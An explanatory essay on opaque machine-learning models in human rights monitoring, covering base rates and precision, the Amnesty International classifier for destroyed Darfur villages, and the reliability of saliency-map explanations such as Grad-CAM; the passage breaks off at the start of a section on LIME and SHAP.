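# Black-box machine learning in human rights monitoring, and whether explanation methods can support trust in it

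## Why machine-learning models are hard to read, and what human rights monitors need from them

Human rights monitoring means collecting, verifying and reporting information about violations of people's rights. Monitors range from UN commissions of inquiry to local groups with four staff. They usually have no training in machine learning, but many use it. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. The derived rule is called a model. Most of the models that monitors use are black boxes, meaning that a user can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model turns one into the other.

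*AI for Human Rights Monitoring* (Mirković, 2025), a policy brief for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, collects examples of how monitors use these models. Researchers have searched satellite images for destroyed villages in Darfur and for attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar. Plan International, a children's charity, sorts human rights documents by topic and by affected group. The Danish Refugee Council trains models on past data to forecast where people will flee. Software can also compare a government's report with press coverage and the files of non-governmental organisations, and flag where the accounts disagree. Monitors also encounter models when a state uses one to decide whom to investigate and somebody has to find out what it does.

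The model's output then has to convince people with very different interests. An analyst wants to know whether an alert is worth spending an afternoon on. For the organisation that publishes the finding, one mistake can damage the credibility of everything else it has reported. A court may have to weigh the finding when deciding whether to imprison someone. The accused state has lawyers and a press office who will look for weaknesses in it.

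### How a model learns from labelled examples

Suppose an organisation wants to find burned villages in satellite images. It collects several thousand small image tiles, and analysts who know the region mark each one "burned" or "intact". Those marks are the labels. To the computer a tile is a list of numbers: 200 by 200 pixels, with three colour values each, make 120,000 of them. One of the simplest models multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

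$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here the $x_i$ are the pixel values, the $w_i$ are the weights and $b$ is a constant. The weights typically start as random numbers, so the first scores are worthless. Training repairs them a little at a time. The computer scores a labelled tile and compares the score with the label by means of a loss $L$, a number that grows as the score gets further from the truth. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a short step in the helpful direction:

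$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. After many passes through the tiles the scores mostly agree with the labels. The organisation then tests the model on tiles that it held back from training.

A neural network repeats this construction in layers. The first layer computes hundreds of weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each (such as setting negative values to zero), and passes the results to the next layer as inputs. Networks for images commonly have millions of weights. No one tells the computer what a burned roof looks like, and training does not favor weights that people can interpret.

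### Why the result resists reading

The owner of such a model can print out every weight, but that doesn't make its predictions easy to follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Lipton (2016) describes a strict test in which a person should be able to take the input and the weights and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but three years is too long by any ordinary standard, and at ten seconds per multiplication, a pass through ten million weights would take more than three years of nonstop work for a single tile.

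Machine-learning models are hard to read partly because of their size and partly because their inputs act in combination. For example, a network might give a high score only when a patch of ground is dark and the land around it is dry, since dark ground in the wet season is often just mud. If 1 means "present" and 0 means "absent", the score is $f(1,1) = 1$, and every other combination gives 0. Removing the darkness lowers the score from 1 to 0, so darkness seems to account for the whole score. Removing the dryness does the same, so the two shares add up to 2 when the score is only 1. A real network can contain a vast number of such interactions, and any method that gives each input its own number has to adopt a convention for splitting the credit.

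Then there is the awkward fact that many different models fit the same data equally well. Say that every burned village in the training set shows both blackened ground ($x_1$) and missing roofs ($x_2$), and that every intact village shows neither. Then $x_1 = x_2$ throughout, and

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,x_1$$

so only the sum of the two weights matters. A model that depends on the ground alone, a model that depends on the roofs alone and every mixture with the same sum give identical scores on all the data the organisation has. They disagree about a village where people took the roofs off in order to rebuild. No accuracy figure from these data can separate the models, and the split that training arrives at depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. This is also how a model can end up with a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not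 the thing its makers want to detect. If all the burned tiles came from one satellite, the tint of that satellite's camera would do the job perfectly well.

Even a single weight on a clearly named input can be misleading. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. He concludes that no type of model is inherently readable. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

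### Secrecy, training and scale

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. A company or state may keep its model secret. The code may be public, but few people have the technical training to read it. Or, as described above, the model's scale and workings can be too complex for anyone to understand, including the engineers who built it and have full access.

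Explanation methods can directly address only the problem of scale, by giving a person something small enough to read in place of a model that is too large. Overcoming secrecy requires disclosure, whether through a freedom of information request, a court order or a leak, and overcoming a lack of training requires acquiring it or hiring someone who has it. Explanation methods can still help somewhat with both problems. Some need only the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, so an outsider with that much access could learn about a model without seeing its code, although an agency that hides a model has little reason to grant it. A plain sentence or a heat map is also easier to read than a table of weights, but a reader who doesn't know what the colours stand for can misread the heat map too.

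These distinctions can help a monitor decide where to focus its effort. A group that trained its own image classifier doesn't face secrecy, and publishing the code would be good practice but wouldn't solve the scale problem. A group investigating a welfare agency may face all three obstacles at once. But if the agency's system turns out to be a short list of rules, secrecy was most of the problem, and an explanation method would add little.

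There are two ways to deal with scale. One is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own rules or weights serve as the explanation, such as a model made up of five yes-or-no questions. The other is to use a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. This lets the organisation keep whichever model performs best, but with less certainty, because the explanation comes from something other than the model and can be wrong about it.

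Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed, and it is easy to confuse with plausibility. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model explains the strategy in words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so it produces what a human player would probably say, which may have little to do with how the first model chose. He makes a similar point about saliency maps, which are heat maps marking the pixels in an image that most influence the output. Changing one pixel may make the map look very different. People also give unfaithful explanations. Lipton cites reports that university officials' appeals to "leadership" or "originality" in admissions decisions often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

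Monitors need not always choose the simple model. Some researchers argue for simple models in high-stakes uses, but Lipton warns against giving up predictive power unless the wish for transparency is well justified. For a monitor, losing predictive power means failing to find some villages.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Why not skip the explanation and ask how often the model is right? For some purposes that is the better question, but a single accuracy figure answers it badly. Precision is the share of a model's alerts that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds. Both need reading together with the base rate, which is the share of real cases among all the items the model runs on. If $r$ is the recall, $\pi$ the base rate and $f$ the share of intact villages that set off a false alarm, then

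$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Take a classifier with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and run it on 10,000 settlements. Only the base rate changes from row to row in this invented example:

| Base rate | Destroyed villages | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
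| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The top row resembles a test set that developers have balanced to include as many burned tiles as intact ones. The bottom row is closer to a search across a whole region, where destruction is rare. In that row, roughly five alerts in six are wrong. Overall accuracy is still about 95 per cent, but a program that never raised an alert would be 99 per cent accurate.

Mirković warns that a model may fail to detect violations against a particular community because the training data under-represent it or leave it out. A model with 90 per cent recall overall can still have recall near zero for the people the monitor most needs to find. An explanation of one alert won't reveal this, so somebody has to measure recall separately for each group, using labelled cases from each.

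### What "trust" can mean

Much of the case for explanations is that they build trust, a word Lipton shows people use loosely. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and an explanation adds nothing. Trust can also mean feeling comfortable with a model, and someone may be more comfortable with one they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose.

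A more demanding sense concerns the difference between the task a model is trained on and the task it is used for. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Test accuracy could not have exposed this problem, because the test data came from the same hospitals under the same practice, so examining how the model made its predictions would have been very useful.

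Finally, Lipton considers trust as willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control does not worsen results on average if the model's errors fall where people also err, but there may always be an advantage in keeping the analyst if the model fails on images that any analyst would read correctly.

It helps monitoring organisations to distinguish trust in a model from reliance on it. Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in the model, which a questionnaire can measure. Reliance is how often the person follows the model's output, which has to be measured by observing their decisions. An analyst may speak highly of a classifier and still open every image, while a sceptical colleague with 585 alerts to clear by Friday accepts most of them without checking. Overreliance means following a model when it is wrong.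 Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Monitors should want explanations to produce appropriate reliance, not just greater trust.

### The standard a finding has to meet

Monitors have no single binding rulebook for digital evidence. The closest is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It sets professional standards for investigations that use publicly available digital information, including satellite images and social media posts.

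One sentence in it requires users to understand the automated processes and software they use, and requires either the users or the developers to be able to explain them in court. It doesn't specify how much explanation is enough. On a modest reading, a developer can satisfy it by describing the training data, the procedure and the error rates on independent tests, which is possible even for a network with millions of weights. On a stricter reading, the witness must also be able to explain why the model flagged a particular village. The sentence appears in a passage on record-keeping and accountability for methods, which favours the modest reading, though a defence lawyer would presumably argue for the stricter one.

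The rest of the standard concerns the finding as a whole. International criminal tribunals generally ask whether an item of evidence is relevant, whether it helps to prove or disprove a fact at issue, and whether its value as evidence outweighs any harm to the fairness of the trial. Judges then decide how much weight to give it, and the way it was collected affects that decision even where the bar for admission is low. International courts usually require proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas commissions of inquiry have mostly worked with "reasonable grounds to believe", so an error rate acceptable to a commission might be too high for a prosecution.

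OHCHR also expects investigators to verify the source, the digital file and the content of online material, and to compare the results for consistency. They should look for corroboration outside the item itself. Anyone who processes data with deep learning must be aware of the risk of bias. A written report should describe the methods well enough for others to replicate them and state the gaps and uncertainties that could affect the findings. The person who testifies in legal proceedings is often the head of the investigation, who has to answer for the whole team's tools and reasoning. Prosecutors must also disclose material that could help the defence, which could plausibly include a run in which the same classifier scored the same village as intact.

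How much a model's opacity matters depends on how monitors use its output. OHCHR notes that open source information can supply leads as well as direct evidence. When an alert is a lead, an analyst opens the image, compares it with earlier ones, checks the location and looks for witnesses. The finding then rests on those steps, and the model's reasons hardly matter to a court. They matter more when the output is itself the finding, as in a count of destroyed villages across thousands of image tiles that nobody will open. Using a model only for leads also has a drawback, because analysts who check its alerts can catch false ones but won't find the villages it missed.

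### The claim that unexplained findings get dismissed

Mirković makes a stronger claim, that human rights findings based on AI-generated data "risk being dismissed if they are not ...". The concern applies especially to state reporting, in which governments account for their record to UN bodies, and other organisations dispute those accounts. To keep their credibility, monitors would have to use systems whose outputs others can understand and challenge. Mirković cites an earlier policy briefing in support but no case in which a court or government rejected a finding for this reason, so the claim is best taken as an informed prediction.

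It also joins two requirements that can be met separately. A finding is attributable if a reader can trace it to its source, such as a particular image taken on a known date at known coordinates. A monitor can achieve that with a completely opaque model if it keeps the link between each alert and the underlying material. A faithful account of why the model gave a tile a score of 0.93 does not help a reader trace the tile to its source.

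The prediction about explainability can guide practice only if explanations are faithful to the model and help the people who receive them judge better. With an unfaithful explanation, the monitor would be defending an inaccurate account of its model. An explanation that led analysts to accept wrong alerts as well as right ones would make a finding more persuasive but less reliable. Lipton warned that when developers tune explanation methods to satisfy their audience, the methods can end up producing plausible but misleading explanations.

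The accused state has a motive to reject the finding whatever the explanation says, and a good explanation may even help it do so. If the monitor discloses that the score depended on dark ground, the state's lawyers can ask whether mud darkened it. For the court, this is a benefit. Lipton argues that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if it offers clear reasoning from falsifiable claims and some way to change the decision if those claims are false. "The score depended on missing roofs in the north-east corner" meets the first condition, since anyone can look at the image and check whether the roofs are there. However, the image cannot show whether the model really relied on that feature.

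## Destroyed villages in Darfur: an accurate image classifier that gives no reasons

Amnesty International helped build a classifier much like the invented one in the previous section. Since 2003, war between Sudan's government and opposition groups has led to killings, displacement and the burning of villages in Darfur, in the west of the country. In 2016 Amnesty's researchers documented a new wave of attacks. The team was small and studied a limited area, and most villages in Darfur do not appear on any map, so the researchers asked the public to help them search.

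### Volunteers, tiles and a borrowed network

Amnesty International's *Using artificial intelligence to scale up human rights research* describes how 28,600 volunteers from 147 countries marked settlements and signs of damage on satellite images online. They made 13 million annotations of 2.6 million image tiles, or about five per tile. Each tile covered about 100 by 100 metres.

Two machine-learning researchers then joined the project. *Witnessing atrocities* (Cornebise, Worrall and colleagues, 2018) first compared the volunteers' labels with those of an expert who had labelled 4,187 tiles. The volunteers' majority vote agreed well with the expert. Adding volunteers per tile improved precision up to a point but made little difference to recall, which suggests that volunteers tended to miss the same things. The researchers thought a fuller tutorial might have helped.

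They then trained a network to recognise human presence, starting from ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer image network already trained to sort everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. Continuing the training from those weights instead of random ones is called fine-tuning. It requires fewer labelled images, because layers that respond to edges and textures in photographs are useful for satellite images too. The network reached 96 per cent accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of inhabited and empty tiles, and the researchers ran it over half a million square kilometres. They also tried it 1,600 kilometres further south, where it detected people almost everywhere in one part of Uganda. The images showed small clusters of huts along all the roads there, although the result had first looked like a failure.

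Detecting destruction required better labels, so three experts marked tiles that contained destroyed villages and neighbouring tiles on similar terrain that did not. This gave 8,841 tiles for training, 1,104 for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and 1,108 for the final test.

In 2018 one of the researchers moved to Element AI, a software company, which continued the work with sharper images, at about half a metre per pixel. The expert labels said only that the destruction happened between 2014 and 2016, so an image from that period might show a village before the attack. The team relabelled a random sample and found that the old labels still held. It then tried 40 variants of ResNet50 and kept the one that did best on the validation tiles, with 91 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall. On the test tiles, precision was 85 per cent and recall was 81 per cent. Some drop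 is normal, since the best validation score out of 40 is partly luck. The account's conclusion gives the recall as 82 per cent, a negligible difference.

These percentages measure the model's agreement with the experts who labelled the tiles. If an attack left no trace that an expert could see from above, the tile is labelled intact, and the model is scored as correct if it also classifies the tile as intact.

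### "Inhabited" or "destroyed"?

Element AI's first design was a binary classifier. For each tile, the network gave the probability that the tile contained destroyed buildings. The team worried that the network could do well just by picking out settlements of any kind from the surrounding desert, because destroyed buildings can only exist where there were buildings.

Suppose a test set has 450 tiles that show destruction, 450 that show empty land and 100 that show intact villages. A detector that responds to every settlement, and so cannot tell a burned village from an intact one, would still classify 900 of the 1,000 tiles correctly. Its recall would be 100 per cent and its precision 82 per cent, scores that look as good as the real model's.

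This is a shortcut, and image classifiers are prone to them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, which the next section discusses. Such models usually fail when conditions change. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training networks on photographs with a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. Each network's score was the chance that it would rank a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The networks scored 0.92 on new photographs with the same watermark pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

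Element AI therefore had its network output three probabilities for each tile: that it contains nothing, intact buildings or destroyed buildings. The network computes each one separately, so they need not add up to 100 per cent. A half-burned village might get 72 per cent for intact buildings and 64 per cent for destroyed ones.

This network has to score an intact village high for "intact" and low for "destroyed". A network that had learned only to detect the presence of buildings could not do both, and training would penalise it on every such tile. Good results on intact villages would therefore rule out the simplest form of this shortcut. But a binary network would be penalised in the same way if its training set included the same villages labelled "no destruction". The protection against the shortcut comes mainly from having enough intact villages in the data, although the separate output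 probably helps by forcing the shared layers to represent intact buildings as well.

Amnesty's account does not report how the two designs compared, or how often the final model mistook an intact village for a destroyed one. It reports only that the model was right on 88 per cent of all tiles without destruction, a group that includes both empty land and intact villages. Knowing the share of intact villages in that group would help establish how often the model raised false alarms over them. If they made up a quarter of the tiles and the model made no mistakes on empty land, it was wrong about 48 per cent of the intact villages. A model that flagged every settlement as destroyed could have reached 88 per cent only if intact villages made up no more than 12 per cent of the tiles.

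Having three outputs does not prevent the network from using shortcuts unrelated to settlement. For example, the images came from two satellites, so the network could have used the camera-tint shortcut described in the previous section. The experts guarded against differences in terrain by choosing neighbouring tiles for comparison. But a village rarely fits inside one tile, and attackers tend to destroy all of it, so neighbouring tiles can look much alike. If tiles from the same village were in both the training and test sets, the network could score well on villages that were partly in its training data. Neither account reports whether the researchers kept all tiles from each village in the same set.

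Outsiders can't easily check the classifier, because the 2018 team withheld its data and code. Publishing them could have revealed the locations of vulnerable villages. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy conflicts with the standard, described in the previous section, that others should be able to replicate an investigation's methods.

### What the scores mean when destruction is rare

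Amnesty's account concludes that a system deployed across Darfur would find 82 per cent of all destruction, and that only 15 per cent of its alerts would be false. The first prediction may hold, but the second depends on how common destruction is. The account does not state the base rate in the test set, though its other figures imply one. The model was right on 82 per cent of the tiles with destruction and 88 per cent of the others, so it raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the others. With the precision formula from the previous section, where $\pi$ is the base rate,

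$$0.85 = \frac{0.82\,\pi}{0.82\,\pi + 0.12\,(1-\pi)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi \approx 0.45$$

About 45 per cent of the test tiles showed destruction. This fits how the experts collected the tiles, and it fits the results described in the account, where missed tiles outnumbered false alarms. At these error rates, that can happen only if more than 40 per cent of the tiles show destruction.

The proportion of destroyed tiles across Darfur as a whole must be very different, but the account gives no figure. If we assume it is 1 per cent, then in a set of 100,000 tiles the model would find 820 of the 1,000 destroyed tiles and miss 180. It would also wrongly flag 12 per cent of the other 99,000, or 11,880 tiles. Only 820 of its 12,700 alerts would be correct, a precision of about 6 per cent.

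This estimate may be too pessimistic. The tiles without destruction in the 2018 data came from around destroyed villages, where a network is more likely to raise a false alarm than over open sand. If the later test tiles were similar, the false-alarm rate across Darfur would be lower than 12 per cent. But to keep 85 per cent precision at a base rate of 1 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.15 per cent, roughly one-eightieth of 12 per cent.

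Searching only the settled tiles would help more. Suppose a habitation model first picks out 10,000 tiles with some trace of settlement and misses none of the destroyed ones. The destruction model would then produce 1,080 false alarms alongside the 820 correct alerts, and precision would rise to 43 per cent. In practice the first model would probably miss some villages, and they might well be the ones attackers had destroyed most thoroughly.

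Even at 6 per cent precision the model could be worth using. Someone who spends half a minute on each tile would need about 830 hours to check all 100,000, but about 106 to check only the alerts. An organisation that published the number of alerts as a count of destroyed tiles, however, would overstate the destruction more than twelvefold. In its account, Amnesty discusses adjusting the threshold for raising an alert to suit the number of people available to check. The team chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the validation tiles, and that threshold is unlikely to suit a search where destruction is rare.

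No explanation of the network would have exposed this problem, because the problem comes from the mixture of tiles. A monitor needs the error rates and a rough idea of the base rate to find it.

### How a saliency map is computed

The account of the Element AI model reports no explanation method. It includes a heat map laid over satellite images, but the colours show only the model's probability of human presence or destruction at each place. An analyst can see where the alerts are but not what in the image produced them.

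A saliency map colours the pixels within a single tile. The simplest kind uses the gradient, as training does, but for the pixels instead of the weights. The computer works out how a small change in each pixel would affect the score:

$$E_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $S$ is the score for "destroyed" before the network converts it to a probability. A pixel gets a bright colour if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. In a model that only adds up weighted pixels, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every tile, but in a deep network it varies between tiles.

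Cornebise and colleagues used such maps on their habitation network, to find mistakes in the volunteers' labels. Raw gradient maps tend to be speckled, so they made altered copies of each tile (rotated, for instance), computed a map for each copy, undid the alteration and averaged the results:

$$\text{saliency}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i^{-1}\Big[\,\big|\nabla_x f(T_i[x])\big|\,\Big]$$

where $T_i$ is the alteration applied to copy $i$ and $f$ is the network's output. They looked at tiles where the network and the label disagreed. In two tiles from the "no human presence" group, the bright areas fell on signs of habitation that the labellers had missed. The researchers say openly that they picked these two by hand. In three tiles picked at random from the same group, the brightness was spread evenly or fell on ambiguous shapes.

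A gradient measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, which can differ from how much that pixel contributed to the score. Suppose part of a network adds up evidence of charring and caps the total at 1. If a tile contains three times the evidence needed to reach the cap, making the charred ground slightly paler doesn't change the score. The gradient there is therefore zero, even though the charring produced the whole score.

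Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works further inside the network. The last layers of an image network hold a set of small grids called feature maps, and the numbers in each grid are high where the image contains some pattern the network has learned. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the score over all $Z$ cells of the grid, which gives the map a single weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

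$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Take an invented case with two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to charred ground and has weight 2, and the other responds to intact roofs and has weight −1:

$$2\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6&-2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix} \ \rightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}6&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

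The software enlarges the final grid and lays it over the image. The charred corner is bright. The right-hand side is blank, even though the intact roofs there lowered the score and a defence lawyer would want to know about them.

### What an analyst could see in one

Houses in Darfur's villages are often tukuls, round huts of mud, wood and straw. A burned one appears as a ring of damaged wall with no roof. A Grad-CAM map of ResNet50's last layer could show that the score depended on a group of huts and not on the dry riverbed beside them, but it is too coarse to show whether a missing roof mattered. ResNet50 shrinks an image by a factor of 32, so a tile 360 pixels wide becomes a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each about 15 metres across at half a metre per pixel. A gradient map is fine enough to show whether the roof mattered, but it is much noisier.

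Either map could help an analyst working through thousands of alerts. If the bright area lies on a cloud shadow or the seam between two images, they have a reason to doubt the alert and perhaps to look for others like it. The map could also show the analyst where to look in a large tile.

But neither map could settle the team's original worry. A network that had learned "destroyed" and one that had learned only "inhabited" would both be sensitive to the pixels where the huts stand, so their maps of a burned village could look the same. A better check, which doesn't require seeing inside the network, would be to run the model on images of the same village before and after an attack. The score for destruction should be low before the attack and high after it.

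A map also shows only what is in the tile. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch added to the training images. It classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that picture could not show why, because the patch was not there to highlight. A classifier could likewise miss a burned village because the tile lacked a familiar cue, and the map would not show the analyst the reason, even if the analyst looked at that tile.

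### Testing whether a map depends on the network

Software can outline burned huts from the image alone, so a saliency map that falls neatly on them may look convincing without showing what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output end to the input, until nothing the network had learned was left. At each step they computed the saliency map again and compared it with the original. If a map describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map a great deal.

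Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network and gives much cleaner pictures, hardly changed. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. Some other methods fell in between. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, but the pattern of positive and negative values was gone.

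In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels so that the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the picture, and an edge detector, which uses no network, gave very similar images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye can mislead. The test is mildly reassuring for Darfur because the 2018 team averaged plain gradients, and the maps from SmoothGrad, the most similar method tested, also changed when the network had learned from shuffled labels.

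Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticised the test because its pictures mostly showed one centred object. Even an untrained network may respond to the only object in view, so its map can resemble the trained network's map without any fault in the method. They made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. On these pictures Guided Backpropagation passed the test, marking both objects for the untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights, but that the behaviour depends on how the experimenter draws the random numbers.

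Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a different problem. Pure noise does extremely well on the test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. The effect is stronger in networks with connections that skip layers, such as ResNet50. When they blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured the change in the score, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients.

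Their argument about the lower layers is weaker for the last of the 17 steps, when those layers were random too, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies. Failing the test is therefore a reason to check the map again on suitable images. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, and neither result shows that an analyst can use the map to spot a shortcut.

### Bright features and empty deserts

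Clark and colleagues tested that use directly on their cat and dog photographs. They trained some networks on photographs where the watermark predicted the animal, some where it was equally common on both animals, and some with no watermarks. They ran five attribution methods on the same test pictures, with and without the watermark. If the maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out mainly for the networks that used it.

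The watermark area stood out for all the networks, with about twice the importance of an average pixel. Whether the picture had a watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance. The difference in training between networks for which the watermark was a clue and those for which it was equally common on both animals explained no more than 3 per cent. An analyst who saw the watermark marked as important would have had almost no basis for saying whether the network relied on it.

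Brightness seemed to matter more. Most of the methods gave less importance to the lightness of the image when pictures were darker. If the same happens with satellite tiles, charred ground would get too little colour and pale sand too much, which would be a problem when searching for burned villages. However, the tests used photographs of everyday things, and the five methods did not include Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, so the result does not automatically apply here.

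*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) compares five explanation methods on three collections of satellite and aerial land-cover images, using ten measures of quality. Grad-CAM had the best overall score, and the paper recommends it as a general starting point. It takes about 0.12 seconds per image, so running it on all 12,700 alerts in the example above would take less than half an hour.

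They also describe a weakness that would matter for villages. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, it discards information about which object the gradient came from. If two huts activate the same feature map but only one affects the score, both receive the same weight. They cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM located only one.

An alternative is to cover part of the image and see whether the score falls, but this test can mislead. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out a patch of farmland, the network's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99, partly because plenty of farmland was still visible and partly because the training images contained no black rectangles. In a search for burned villages, a black patch might even look like a burn scar.

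They acknowledge that their quality scores also need to be read with caution. Nobody knows what the correct explanation of a network's output is, so the scores measure properties such as stability. On one measure of stability, random noise scored better than every real method in two of the three collections. They also cite a review of about 200 publications on explaining satellite-image models. Only 16 of these measured the quality of the explanations, and most of the others judged the explanations by looking at them.

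*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) includes saliency maps for a model that links satellite images to places. The bright areas marked rivers and water edges in rainforest but were much harder to interpret in deserts, which suggests that such maps are less reliable where the land looks the same everywhere. The images came from Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose pixels are 10 metres wide, so the result is weak evidence about half-metre images of huts. It is more relevant to monitors who can afford only free imagery such as this.

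Saliency maps might be more informative if monitors combined them instead of reading them one at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into labelled regions and averages the saliency within each. A monitor could then compare the saliency of walls, shadows and bare ground across thousands of tiles and find patterns that no single map can show. However, averaging cannot correct a saliency method that favours bright objects regardless of what the network has learned.

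### How monitors document burned villages now

Amnesty International concluded that organisations like it could not yet make such tools part of their research. A single set of high-resolution images covering all of Darfur would cost several million dollars. Training data were scarce, the work depended on donated help, and a map of surviving villages could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Researchers also needed the technical knowledge to interpret precision and recall. Amnesty did not list the lack of reasons for individual alerts as an obstacle.

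Satellite monitoring of human rights violations predates the use of neural networks. Marx (2013), in *A New Approach to Detecting Mass Human Rights Violations Using Satellite Imagery*, used free images from Landsat, a US satellite programme, to detect where and when villages in Darfur burned between 2002 and 2008, at intervals as short as two weeks. In 2015, the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative published a guide to interpreting images of burned tukuls by eye.

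Recent investigations in Darfur combine several kinds of evidence. The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University examined attacks on 41 farming communities near the city of El Fasher between 31 March and 12 June 2024. Just Security's *Report Offers New Evidence of Starvation Crimes in Darfur* describes how the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, razed villages that supplied the city with food. According to Dabanga's *Yale HRL*, the researchers reached their finding with "high confidence" from NASA heat readings, high-resolution images and vegetation indices. The most common vegetation index compares the near-infrared light that healthy plants reflect with the red light they absorb:

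$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{red}}$$

It falls when plants burn or die, but also in a drought, so it can't establish arson by itself. However, a witness can explain it to a court in a few sentences, and an opponent can recalculate it from the same image.

Sudan Witness, a project that maps burnt villages, sorts its findings into levels of confidence, each with minimum requirements. Its investigators compare NASA heat data with satellite images, media reports, and photographs and videos from the ground. Such a project could use a classifier's alert as a lead.

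Researchers are still developing automatic detection. *Near–Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning and Satellite Imagery* (2025) presents a lightweight network designed to find burned areas quickly in frequent commercial images, without labelled examples. That would remove the need for thousands of volunteers, but someone would still have to establish what had burned and who set it alight.

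## The husky and wolf study: how LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction

A small, much-cited experiment tested whether explanations help people notice when a classifier relies on a shortcut. The researchers deliberately planted a shortcut in a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They generated the explanations with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME and a related method, SHAP, submit altered inputs to a model and compare the scores. Unlike gradient-based saliency maps, they need no access to the model's weights, and they work on text and tables as well as images.

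*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about 30 people at some 20 organisations about their use of explanations. The most common type was feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in one prediction. The most common feature attributions were Shapley values, which SHAP computes.

### A classifier that looked for snow

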